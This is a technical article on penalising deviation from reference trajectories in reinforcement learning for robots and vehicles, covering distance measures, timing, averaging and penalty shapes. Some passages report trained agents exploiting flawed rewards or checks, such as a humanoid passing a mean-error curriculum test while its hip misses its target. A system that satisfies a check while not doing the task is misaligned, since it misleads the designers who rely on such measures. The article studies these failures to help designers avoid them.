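# Penalising deviation from a reference trajectory in reinforcement learning, and how it can distort the objective

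## Rewards, reference trajectories and penalties for leaving them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number, calculated from a formula the designer writes, that grades what the agent has just done without giving it the correct answer. In robotics and automated driving, designers often also supply a reference trajectory, a sequence of states fixed in advance for the agent to follow, such as a planned path or a recorded human movement. They then subtract reward when the agent departs from it. This deviation penalty can speed up learning considerably, but it also tends to change which behaviour scores best, so the agent may keep close to the path at the expense of the task.

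### A robot and its reward

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a warehouse floor to a loading bay. Its state $s_t$ at step $t$ contains whatever affects what happens next: its position, heading and speed, and the locations of the shelves. Its action $a_t$ is a command to the wheels. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The designer sets the reward to 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. This is the task reward, which is meant to measure the outcome the designer wants, before any other terms are added.

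The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of its rewards after the reward at each step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for arriving is multiplied by about 0.61 if the robot takes 50 steps and about 0.45 if it takes 80, so the quicker route has the higher return. Wheels slip and people walk past, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over such chance events. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. There can be several optimal policies, for example when two routes are equally quick. If the designer changes the reward, the set of optimal policies may change, even though the robot and the floor stay the same.

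A reward for success alone is simple to write but makes learning hard. The robot's wheel commands are more or less random at first, so it may wander for thousands of steps without reaching the bay. Each of these attempts returns 0, whether the robot nearly arrived or circled a pillar. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same problem in industrial process control, where an agent that seldom reaches its goal gets very little signal early in training.

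Designers usually address sparse reward with reward shaping, which adds to the task reward to guide learning. The warehouse robot might receive a small reward for every metre it moves closer to the bay. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes shaping as the most straightforward remedy, but warns that naive shaping can alter the task so that the optimal policy no longer does what the designer intended. Shaping that rewards only changes in a number assigned to each state avoids this problem.

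The benefit of reward shaping depends on the problem. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. Both gave 100 for success. The shaped reward also graded the direction and size of each move, while the other only subtracted 1 per step. Over five training runs, the agent with the step penalty learned more slowly but reached the same performance by the end. The unshaped reward presumably worked because the agent reached the target by chance often enough to learn from it, which might not happen in a longer or more obstructed task. Many recent robotics projects still rely on sparse outcome rewards alone, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026).

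### Where references come from

Distance to the goal is a crude guide. It draws the warehouse robot straight towards the bay even when a shelf is in the way, whereas a reference path can go round the shelf.

Reference paths often come from planning software. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses a rapidly-exploring random tree, a planner that grows a branching set of collision-free motions until one branch reaches the goal. The planner needs far less computation than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't account for the robot arm's dynamics and its paths are jerky. In driving, the map already provides a reference, the lane's centre line. Racing systems can compute an ideal line round the track beforehand, as in *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026).

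People are the other main source of reference trajectories. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to follow 700 hours of motion capture (recordings of human movement), or over 100 million frames. *OpenREAD* (2025), a driving model, uses the path a vehicle took in recorded data as its reference. A learned model can also generate the reference as needed. *VLA-Stem* (2026) describes a safety mechanism for robot arms that follows short path segments proposed by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

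Each of these sources leaves out information relevant to the task. A lane centre line does not include a parked van, and a dancer's joints do not bend quite like a robot's. A reference is called feasible if the agent's body and environment allow the agent to follow it, but the ways people obtain references do not guarantee feasibility.

### The penalised objective

With a reference in hand, the designer asks the agent to maximise

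$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big( R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, c(d_t) \big)\right].$$

Here $d_t$ is the deviation at step $t$, the gap between the agent's state and the reference. The deviation measure expresses this gap as a number, often a Euclidean distance, and may compare the agent either with the reference state due at that moment or with the nearest point on the path. The function $c$ turns the deviation into a penalty, for instance by squaring it, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ converts that penalty into units of task reward. The weight therefore determines how much task reward the agent should give up to be a little closer to the reference.

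In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a car receives a reward of 1 for each unit of distance it advances along the lane, a small reward for speed and another for completing the route. It loses 40 if it crashes or leaves the road. It also loses an amount equal to its sideways offset from the lane centre divided by the lane's width, with a weight of 1. A car half a lane width off centre therefore loses 0.5 at every step, which cancels half a unit of progress. Eighty such steps reduce the total reward by as much as a crash, before discounting. Whether the car gains reward by swinging out around an obstacle, and how widely it should swing, depends on these numbers.

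The weight on a deviation penalty is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the deviation. *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026) gives progress along the desired line a weight of 2 and sideways deviation a weight of 0.1. The deviation weight is not directly comparable with the one in the driving reward, though it looks far more lenient, because the rover's deviation is a plain distance and the car's is a fraction of a lane.

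Many systems reward closeness to the reference instead of penalising distance from it. *PHUMA* (2025) lists the reward terms of BeyondMimic, a widely used method for training humanoids to reproduce recorded movements. One term is $\exp(-d^2/0.3^2)$, where $d$ is the error in body position. A perfect match gets the full reward, an error of 0.3 gets 37% of it and an error of 0.6 gets less than 2%. This term equals a constant reward of 1 minus a penalty of $1 - \exp(-d^2/0.3^2)$, so it fits the general objective with a constant added. The constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long. But if the agent can affect when the episode ends, a reward for closeness gives it a reason to keep going, while a penalty alone gives it a reason to end the episode early by any available means.

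### What the penalty is for

Designers use this formula for at least three purposes, and whether a shift in the optimal policy counts as a fault depends on the purpose. It helps to ask what the designer would do with the penalty if the agent could find the optimal policy instantly, without any training.

A deviation penalty is an aid to learning if the designer would delete it when the agent could learn without it. Ota and colleagues say theirs is meant to speed up training by discouraging search far from the reference. They trained a six-jointed industrial arm, penalising distance from a planner's path and rewarding progress along it. For comparison, they also trained the arm with both terms set to zero. They scored all the agents on the task part of the reward alone, which is the right test for this sort of penalty. Over five random seeds, the agents with a reference learned faster and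 more steadily, and those whose reference was updated during training with the agent's own best path did better still. Because the penalty and the progress reward were always included or removed together, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the penalty. Ota and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of shaping may alter the optimal solution, and any lasting change is undesirable when the penalty is meant only to aid learning.

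In other cases the designer would keep the penalty because staying close to the reference is part of the task. If the task is to perform a particular dance, a robot that reaches the end of the music with different movements has not done it. Luo and colleagues build closeness into their definition of success by counting an attempt as failed once the height of the robot's root (the base of its body), hands or feet differs from the reference by more than 0.25 metres. Such a penalty belongs to the task reward, and the only question is whether it is weighted correctly against the other terms.

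The designer may also keep the penalty to restrain the agent, because they are unsure what it will do far from behaviour that someone already trusts. In *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (2026), a conventional controller steers a microscopic robot that pushes cells through moving liquid, and a learned policy adds a correction to each command. The reward penalises distance from the reference curve, with a weight of 0.12, and the squared size of the correction, with a weight of 0.005, and adds 8 for success. The policy therefore has two references, the curve and the conventional controller's commands. The designers knowingly accept that the second penalty keeps corrections small even where larger ones might score somewhat better on the task.

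Real penalties often serve more than one of these purposes, and the purposes can conflict. A term that belongs in the finished objective may get in the way while the agent is still learning the task. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) measured this in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, using penalties for jerky, effortful and uneven movement rather than for leaving a reference. On four simulated manipulation tasks, with a quarter of the total weight on those penalties, agents succeeded 62.1% of the time when trained on the full reward from the start and 97.6% when they learned the task first and faced the penalties only later. A deviation penalty could easily do the same harm if the agent needs to explore away from the reference to learn the task. But if the reference leads to the goal, the penalty may help exploration, as it seems to have done for the industrial arm.

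### Copying a demonstrator and tracking a path

Behavioural cloning, an older technique that also uses a reference, is easy to confuse with the penalised objective. It trains a network by supervised learning to output the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded state, so it needs a record of actions. A deviation penalty is computed from the states the agent reaches, and the agent must find the actions itself through a great deal of trial and error. This is why a lane centre line, which contains no steering commands, can serve as a reference. *OpenREAD* uses reinforcement learning but closely resembles behavioural cloning. Its trajectory reward compares the path the model proposes for the next three seconds with the path in the recording, so the model is in effect learning to reproduce the recorded driver's choices.

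The other is classical tracking control. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers in this tradition first convert the task into a reference trajectory and then build a controller to follow it. A standard choice is model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the machine to repeatedly compute the commands with the lowest predicted cost over the next short stretch of time. The cost is typically the squared deviation from the reference. The objective above then has no $R$ term, and the task influences the controller only through the reference.

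Song and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent to fly a racing drone on this squared-deviation cost. It followed the trajectory less accurately than model predictive control did, both on a simple model of the drone and on a more realistic one. This suggests that an engineer who has a decent model and wants only accurate tracking has little reason to use reinforcement learning. Its advantage is that it can optimise $R$ directly. The two traditions do overlap, though. Contouring control, a variant of model predictive control, maximises progress along a path while minimising deviation from it, which is effectively a penalised objective.

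### Current use

The best count of how common these penalties are comes from automated driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its table of reward terms lists 38 papers that penalise sideways offset from the lane centre or a planned trajectory, and 26 that reward reaching the destination or finishing the task. Only six papers appear in both groups. Of the 38, 28 also reward the car for its speed. Most of the 38 therefore reward the car for driving at a suitable speed near the reference, but not for arriving.

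The reference often also determines when an episode ends. In 29 of the papers, this happens when the car strays too far from it, typically by two or three metres, and the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. Eleven papers use both the penalty and the cut-off, so 56 of the roughly 100 use at least one. Delavari and colleagues classify the penalty under safety, which suggests that it is either a restraint or part of the objective. But the penalty also gives the car feedback at every step, whereas a reward for arrival comes only once, and this may be just as much a reason for its popularity.

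In humanoid robotics, following the reference has become the whole task. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) present *mjlab*, a free software package for training robots in simulation. One of its three standard examples is a motion-imitation task for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The reward is a weighted sum of terms that compare the robot's overall position and orientation, the relative poses of its body parts and their velocities with a recorded clip, plus a penalty for self-collision. It has no separate term for achieving a goal, and robots trained on it have performed a triple spin kick. The package's cube-lifting task uses no reference trajectory. Its staged reward is for moving the gripper towards the cube and then for lifting it. By November 2026 other groups were building on the imitation task. *RedirectMimic* (2026), for example, starts from an existing motion tracker and trains it to depart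 from the reference in selected places.

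## How distance from a reference is measured

The deviation $d_t$ in the penalised objective is usually a Euclidean distance. If the agent's state is the list $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the reference state is $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$, then

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2},$$

where the weights $w_i$ are often all 1. When the state is a pair of map coordinates, this is the length of a straight line across the floor. Most reference states contain more than a position, however, and the designer then has to decide which variables to include, which units to use and how heavily to weight each one. The task seldom settles these choices.

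### Variables, units and weights

Suppose the warehouse robot's reference specifies a heading as well as a position. Robot A is off by 0.5 metres and 0.1 radians (about 6°), and robot B is off by 0.2 metres and 0.4 radians (about 23°). In metres and radians, with every weight equal to 1, A's distance is 0.51 and B's is 0.45, so A is farther from the reference. If the software reports headings in degrees instead, A's distance becomes 5.8 and B's becomes 22.9. The change of unit alone has reversed the ranking and made B's distance about four times A's.

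LaValle (2020), in *Important Metric Spaces for Motion Planning*, likewise warns people who write planning software that radians and degrees produce very different distances when used with the same constant. *Guaranteed Collision Detection With Toleranced Motions* (2013) lists the mismatch between angles and lengths among the "irresolvable defects" of distances between poses. One workaround treats a shift in position as a kind of rotation, but according to *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance* (2016), it needs a scaling factor set empirically for each application.

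LaValle describes a partial fix, which is to measure how far the most displaced point of the robot's body is from where it should be, so that everything is in metres. If A and B are discs with a radius of 0.5 metres, this distance is 0.55 for A and 0.40 for B. If their radius is 2 metres, it is 0.70 for A and 0.99 for B. The ranking still reverses, but now for a physical reason, which is that a heading error moves the rim of a larger robot further. No efficient way to compute this distance is known for most robots. It also does not account for the task. A robot that has to slide forks under a pallet may need an accurate heading far more than its size suggests.

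Designers find by trial and error what distance should count the same as a given angle. In the BeyondMimic reward that *PHUMA* lists, the position and rotation terms have equal weight and scales of 0.3 metres and 0.4 radians, so a position error of 0.3 metres lowers the reward as much as a rotation error of 0.4 radians (about 23°). *BeyondMimic* (2025) describes such scales as nominal errors "determined empirically".

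*Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* uses no scales. The car's reward for position is $1/(1+l^2)$, where $l$ is its distance from the racing line, and its reward for heading has the same form. The trade-off between position error and heading error therefore depends on the units. A heading error of 10° reduces the heading reward by 3% if it is measured in radians and by 99% if it is measured in degrees.

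Even when errors are measured in the same unit, equal errors can have different effects. Ota and colleagues measured their industrial arm's distance from its reference in joint angles and weighted all six joints equally. On an arm with a 1-metre reach, a 0.1-radian error at the base can move the tip 10 centimetres, while the same error at a joint 10 centimetres from the tip moves it 1 centimetre. LaValle suggests giving more weight to the first links in a chain because every later link moves with them.

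*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) calls this tuning laborious and task-specific for a whole human body. It replaces the fixed weights with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's current errors from a list of zeros. The harder the errors are to distinguish from zeros, the higher the reward. As the agent improves, the discriminator becomes more sensitive to whichever errors remain. The designers still choose which errors to include.

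Sometimes a variable is deliberately left out of the distance measure so that the agent can vary it without direct penalty. *KinTwin* (2025) describes a system that reproduces recorded human movement in a simulated body. The system does not penalise the absolute height of the pelvis, because the simulated floor may not line up exactly with the floor of the recording room. BeyondMimic's reward compares some body parts with targets that move with the robot, so a humanoid that has drifted sideways can still earn the full reward on those terms if its pose is right.

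The agent can also use an unpenalised joint in ways nobody wanted. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground with no penalty on its waist joint, because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The waist stayed twisted at its 45° limit on every step. The logged statistics did not reveal the fault, since the robot fell less often with it (2.8% of cases, against 5.3% after Bora corrected it) and earned a higher reward.

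### Which point on the reference to compare

The designer also has to choose which reference state to compare with the agent's state. A time-indexed comparison uses the reference state for the same step, so $d_t = \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t \rVert$. A nearest-point comparison uses the closest reference state, so $d_t = \min_k \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_k \rVert$.

Suppose a vehicle follows a straight path exactly, at the intended speed of 2 metres per second, but sets off one second late, so it is always 2 metres behind its reference. Under the time-indexed comparison, its deviation is 2 metres at every step, which adds up to 1,200 metres over a one-minute drive at ten steps per second, while under the nearest-point comparison it is zero. A second vehicle runs on time but drives 1.5 metres to one side of the path, scraping along the shelves. Its deviation is 1.5 metres at every step under both comparisons.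 The time-indexed comparison therefore gives the vehicle hitting the shelves a smaller deviation than the late one. To catch up, the late vehicle has to exceed the reference speed, which takes four seconds at 2.5 metres per second.

Control engineers call these two problems trajectory tracking and path following. Tracking adds a requirement about "when to be where", as *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Constrained Output Path Following* (2015) puts it. *Path-Following through Control Funnel Functions* (2018) describes this as one of tracking's main drawbacks unless the designer chooses the timing very carefully, and gives the example of a reference that follows a winding, hilly road at constant speed. A vehicle that sensibly slows for a climb or a bend falls behind this reference even if it stays on the road.

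A time-indexed comparison is appropriate when timing is part of the task. A dancer who performs every step correctly but a second behind the music has made a mistake. For the warehouse robot, a second's delay may hardly matter, and the discount factor in the task reward already accounts for it.

Nearest-point comparison has its own faults because it discards both the order and the timing of the reference. A vehicle that drives the path backwards or parks on it has no measured deviation. If the path leads to the far end of an aisle and back along the same line, a robot that turns round halfway has none either. Designers therefore pair the measure with a separate reward for moving along the path. Ota and colleagues number the points on the path in order and reward the arm according to how far its nearest point has advanced in that sequence. The racing car gets a separate reward for matching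 a target speed.

Progress rewards of this kind can be wrong where the path comes close to itself. On a hairpin whose two legs are 1 metre apart, a robot that drifts 0.6 metres from the outward leg towards the return leg is closer to the return leg. Its nearest-point number then jumps ahead, and the robot gets credit for a bend it has not driven. A designer can prevent this by searching for the nearest point only within a short stretch ahead of the previous one.

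*Learning Time-optimized Path Tracking with or without Sensory Feedback* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) matches points by distance travelled instead. After each action, the program moves a marker along the reference by the length of the path the robot has just covered, then measures the gaps between corresponding points on the two paths. The marker advances only as far as the robot travels, so being late does not add to the deviation, and a separate reward for covering more of the path encourages speed. The marker also cannot jump from one side of a hairpin to the other. But if the robot weaves from side to side, it travels a long way with little progress, so the marker gets ahead of it and the measured deviation grows.

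### Stretching time to match two sequences

Dynamic time warping is a compromise between fixed timing and no timing. It pairs the frames of two sequences in order, starting with the two first frames, ending with the two last, and never going backwards in either sequence. One frame can be paired with several frames of the other sequence, which in effect stretches time. The distance between the sequences is the smallest total gap that any such pairing gives. If the late vehicle waits at the start for a second and then drives the whole path, all the waiting frames pair with the first reference frame and the total is zero. A vehicle that drives the path backwards gets a large total, because the frames must be paired in order.

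The method still adds up gaps frame by frame, which can go wrong when the important part of a task is brief. Suppose a recording shows a finger pressing a button, and its height above the button in successive frames is 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. One robot copies every frame except the press, so its finger goes down to 2 centimetres and comes back up. Every frame in the recording has an exact match except the one at 0, so the total distance is 2. A second robot presses the button but holds its finger 1 centimetre too high in each of the other ten frames, so its total distance is 10. By this measure, the robot that never touches the button is five times closer to the recording than the one that presses it.

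Huey, Wang and colleagues (*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, 2025) studied agents that learn a task from one video whose timing doesn't match their own. They argue that matching individual frames doesn't ensure that the agent goes through the steps in order or keeps making progress. Their reward instead estimates the probability that the agent has covered the frames in the right order. The finger that stops short of the button should do badly on this reward, because missing one frame also reduces the credit for later ones. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the average normalised return rose from 0.11 with the best frame-matching method to 0.50 with the new reward. On simulated humanoid tasks, the average return rose from 6.55 to 43.3.

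Another option is to let the agent control the pace of the reference. In *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a single recording of a movement, such as a jump, and edited a few key moments to make the jump longer or shorter. A longer jump needs more time in the air, so if the reference ran at its original speed, the robot would have to land too early to follow it. Huang and colleagues first trained a humanoid at that fixed speed. They then added one small network that adjusts the pace to between a quarter and twice the original, and another that corrects the robot's movements to match.

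In simulation, the average error at the key moments fell from 200.4 to 94.8 millimetres. The success rate barely changed, rising from 85.7% to 86.8% overall and falling by one percentage point on the harder edits. Both networks were introduced together, so the improvement in accuracy cannot be attributed to timing alone. The limits on the pace also matter, because an agent that could reduce the pace to zero could hold an easy pose indefinitely with almost no measured error.

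### Straight lines through walls

Euclidean distance doesn't account for obstacles. Suppose the reference path runs down the middle of one warehouse aisle and the robot is in the middle of the next, halfway along a rack 20 metres long. The robot is 3 metres from the path in a straight line, but to reach the nearest point on it, the robot has to drive 23 metres: 10 to the end of the rack, 3 across and 10 back. While it drives towards the end of the rack, its nearest-point deviation stays at 3 metres. If it presses against the rack instead, its deviation falls at once to perhaps 2 metres.

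Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, trained a simulated two-legged robot with a reward based on its straight-line distance to a goal in a maze, and it learned to press itself against the nearest wall. They replaced the single distant goal with ten waypoints, each close enough for straight-line distance to be a fair guide, and the final navigator got through the maze in all seven test runs. Trott (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, describes the general problem as one of local optima, where the agent has not reached the goal but every small move takes it farther away.

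A better measure is travel distance, the length of the shortest route the agent could actually take. *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides travel distance by straight-line distance to get a detour ratio, which is about 7.7 for the robot in the wrong aisle. In the most maze-like of the paper's test sets for a simulated drone, the median ratio was 2.74. Computing travel distance normally requires a map, which a drone exploring an unfamiliar building does not have, so the paper's drone builds one with its camera as it flies. The program treats unexplored space as open until the drone sees a wall there. When it does, the estimated distance to the goal goes up and the drone loses reward, so flying into a dead end and out again earns nothing overall.

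A drone trained using travel distance reached its goal in 96.3% of test flights, against 59.6% for an earlier system that rewarded straight-line progress and had the same amount of training. The distance measure accounts for only part of the difference, because the newer system also had a memory of the obstacles it had seen and a penalty for flying where its camera was not pointing. The designers still had to choose weights, and they chose to weight each metre up to three times as heavily near a wall as in open space.

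A distance learned from experience can also mislead the agent. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses a network that represents the agent's situation and its goal as two points in an abstract space, where the distance between them indicates how far the agent still has to go. The network was tested on maze positions that were close in a straight line but far apart along the maze's paths. The learned distance tended to direct the agent towards the wall when the space was an ordinary flat one, but not when it was curved, which suits the branching layout of a maze better. Checking only how well the learned distance correlated with travel distance over the whole maze would have missed this problem, because straight-line distance also correlates with travel distance at that scale.

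### What an average hides

A robot has many joints and a motion has many steps, so designers often average the error over all of them. Bora shows how much a single bad joint can disappear in such an average. Suppose the reference covers $|\mathcal{J}|$ joints and $T$ steps. One joint misses its target by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and every other error is at most $\epsilon$. The large miss fills only $\rho T$ of the $|\mathcal{J}|T$ entries in the average, so the mean error $\bar{e}$ satisfies

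$$\bar{e} \le \frac{\rho\, e^*}{|\mathcal{J}|} + \epsilon.$$

A test that passes the robot whenever $\bar{e}$ is below a threshold $\tau$ will therefore accept any miss smaller than $|\mathcal{J}|(\tau - \epsilon)/\rho$. With ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians and a miss lasting 30% of the motion, the test accepts misses of up to 8.3 radians if the other joints are perfect. That is more than a full turn. No joint on the robot can be that far off, so the test cannot fail a robot for one bad joint.

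Bora's humanoid passed a test of this kind while learning to lift one leg. Its training followed a curriculum, a schedule that makes the task harder as the agent improves. Whenever the mean error was under 0.25 radians, the program raised the target height of the lift. The logged mean was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, and the program raised the target seven times without once holding it back, about as fast as its settings allowed. But the lifting hip was missing its target by 59°, or about 1.03 radians, and the robot was keeping both feet on the ground. It could not have followed this reference without toppling over. The hip added only about 0.03 radians to the mean, because it was one of ten joints and the miss lasted for 30% of the motion. A further check that the robot had not fallen also missed the problem, because a robot with both feet down is in little danger of falling.

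Bora recommends testing the largest error among the joints that the motion actually uses, and checking the outcome directly. The lifted foot must carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and reach a minimum height. Bora also recommends counting how often a curriculum blocks advancement, since one that never does gives no evidence about whether the robot has learned the skill. These findings come from one author's single training lineage, in simulation and with one random seed, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. The bound is arithmetic, though, and applies to any average of this form.

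Distance from a reference is commonly averaged over the body. *FlowHMR* (2026), which trains a model to recover human movement from video, follows an established rule that counts a simulated attempt as a failure if the mean position error over the body exceeds 0.5 metres at any step. Checking every step catches brief failures that an average over time could hide, but averaging over the body can still hide a large error in one part. If the rule covers 20 body parts, a hand 1 metre out of place adds only 0.05 metres to the mean.

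The same dilution affects rewards. One of BeyondMimic's position terms averages the squared error over the body, then applies an exponential. With 20 body parts, a robot with one hand half a metre out of place and no other error would still receive 87% of that term. A robot meant to wave could therefore earn most of the term while hardly raising its hand.

Ota and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising only the arm's maximum distance from the reference along its path. But a single faulty frame in a motion recording can then determine the whole score, and the score improves only when the agent's worst point does. A maximum is therefore better suited to testing whether a robot has mastered a movement than to guiding it while it learns.

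## How the penalty changes the best policy

Once the designer has chosen a deviation measure, the effect of the penalty depends on its weight and on the function applied to the distance. A problem with one variable is enough to show how. Suppose a robot only has to choose where to stop along a shelf. The task reward is $-(x-10)^2$, which is highest at 10, and the reference says 6. With a squared penalty, the robot maximises

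$$-(x-10)^2 - \lambda(x-6)^2.$$

The derivative is zero at $x = (10+6\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, a weighted average of 10 and 6. With $\lambda = 1$, the best stopping point is 8, where the robot gives up 4 units of task reward. With $\lambda = 9$, it is 6.4. For any positive, finite $\lambda$, the best stopping point is strictly between 6 and 10.

### Squared, absolute and exponential penalties

With an absolute penalty, $\mu|x-6|$, the best stopping point is instead $10 - \mu/2$ until it reaches the reference at $\mu = 8$. It stays at 6 for any larger weight. The threshold is 8 because that is the slope of the task reward at the reference, or how much the robot would gain per unit of distance by starting to leave it. Above that weight, the penalty per unit of distance exceeds the gain.

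Optimisation theory has a general version of both results. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that a squared penalty for breaking a constraint enforces it fully only as the weight goes to infinity. A penalty proportional to the violation can enforce it at a finite weight, which *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) proves under conditions that hold here. The threshold weight is the constraint's multiplier, which measures how much the objective would improve if the constraint were slightly relaxed.

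The two penalties also treat small and large gaps differently. A squared penalty with $\lambda = 1$ halves any gap between the task's best position and the reference, so a gap of 1 becomes 0.5 and a gap of 20 becomes 10. An absolute penalty with $\mu = 2$ reduces any gap of at least 1 by 1 unit, so the gap of 1 disappears and the gap of 20 becomes 19. The absolute penalty therefore suits a designer who wants the robot to ignore minor reasons to leave the path but make a big detour when there is a good reason.

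An exponential penalty, $\kappa\,(1-\exp(-(x-6)^2/\sigma^2))$, is flat near the reference and far from it. With $\sigma = 1$, the best stopping point barely changes until $\kappa$ reaches about 15, when the best point jumps from 10 to 6.27.

| Penalty weight | Best $x$, squared | Best $x$, absolute | Best $x$, exponential ($\sigma=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 9.50 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 6.80 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
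| 8 | 6.44 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| 16 | 6.24 | 6.00 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 6.04 | 6.00 | 6.04 |

The jump makes learning harder, because most reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps. At $\kappa = 10$ the best position is still 10, but an agent that starts near the reference can settle at a local optimum at 6.43, where the total score is 4.4 lower. At $\kappa = 100$ the problem is reversed, since an agent that starts at 10 gets almost no signal that 6 is better.

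The exponential rewards used for humanoids have the same two flat regions, at very small and very large errors. Under BeyondMimic's position term, as *PHUMA* lists it, an error of 1 centimetre lowers the reward by about 0.1%. Reducing an error from 1 metre to 0.9 adds about 0.0001 to the reward, whereas reducing it from 0.3 metres to 0.2 adds 0.27. Designers have tried several fixes. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) starts training with a wide exponential and narrows it steadily, so the agent learns the rough movement before the detail. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a squared penalty to the exponential, so the reward keeps falling as large errors grow. *KinTwin* uses squared errors throughout and cites earlier work in which squared errors gave more precise tracking.

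### Drift close to the reference

Bora proves that the flat region near the reference lets an agent drift. The proof considers a humanoid with a commanded speed of zero, so its reference is standing still. If the robot drifts at speed $v$, it earns $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$ for obeying the command. Let $g(v)$ be every other effect of drifting on its return. For example, balancing may be easier while stepping slightly forward than while standing still.

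The exponential has zero slope at $v = 0$. If $g$ slopes upward there, the total rises as the robot starts to move, so standing still cannot be optimal. With an absolute penalty $\mu|v|$, the slope of the total just above zero is $g'(0) - \mu$, so standing still is a local optimum whenever $\mu$ is greater than $g'(0)$.

In Bora's simulation $\sigma$ was 0.5 metres per second, so a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second would still earn 85% of the reward. The robot crept forward every time it was told to stand. After Bora added an absolute penalty with a weight of 1.5, which applied only when the command was zero, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. Bora does not report the drift speed before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The remaining drift presumably comes from imperfect learning, because the proof shows that the optimum is exactly zero when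 the weight is large enough. The proof itself applies to any penalty that is flat at the reference, including a squared one.

A squared penalty can also leave an error when nothing in the task pulls the agent away from the reference. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) trained a simulated car to keep a set gap behind another car moving at constant speed. The reward penalised the gap error, the control command and jerky acceleration. The car settled 0.27 metres from the correct gap with squared penalties and 0.003 metres with absolute penalties. But a conventional optimiser working from the equations of motion reached practically zero error with both, so the 0.27-metre error arose because the learning algorithm had failed to find the optimal policy.

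The likely reason is that the squared penalty for being 0.27 metres out was only about 0.0001 per step, whereas the absolute penalty would have been about 0.006. The car's total cost was within 1.3% of the best possible. The absolute penalties, however, produced sharp spikes in the rate of change of acceleration. Wang and colleagues got the error below 1 centimetre without such spikes by keeping the squared penalties and adding another for error accumulated over time.

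Squared penalties can also cause trouble when values are large, because they grow without limit. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) penalised squared speed on tasks where a robot must reach a pose and hold it. With a penalty weight of 1, a simulated arm held its target for 0.008 seconds in one run. When they capped the squared speed at 4, it held the target for 9.46 seconds, compared with 14.58 seconds with no speed penalty. They attribute the failure to rare fast movements, which produced extreme returns that the network estimating future reward could not fit. But the cap also reduces the penalty for fast movement, so some of the recovery may come from a better objective. A squared deviation penalty could fail in the same way early in training, when the agent is often far from the reference.

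### Three routes across a grid

A real agent chooses among whole routes, and the best one can change abruptly as the weight rises. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, from $(0,0)$ to $(6,0)$. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting and the robot cannot wait. A planner chose the reference route to avoid a pallet that is no longer there, so it goes up 2 squares, across 6 and down 2, which takes 10 steps. The straight route takes 6 steps. A compromise route goes up 1, across 6 and down 1, which takes 8.

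The total deviation of each route is the sum of its squared distances from the reference after every step. On the straight route, the nearest-point distances are 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, which gives a total of 14. On the compromise, five positions are at distance 1 and the rest are on the reference, which gives 5. The time-indexed totals are larger because the robot is ahead of schedule as well as off the path.

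| Route | Steps | Squared, nearest-point | Squared, time-indexed | Absolute, nearest-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | 14 | 42 | 8 |
| Compromise | 8 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Reference | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

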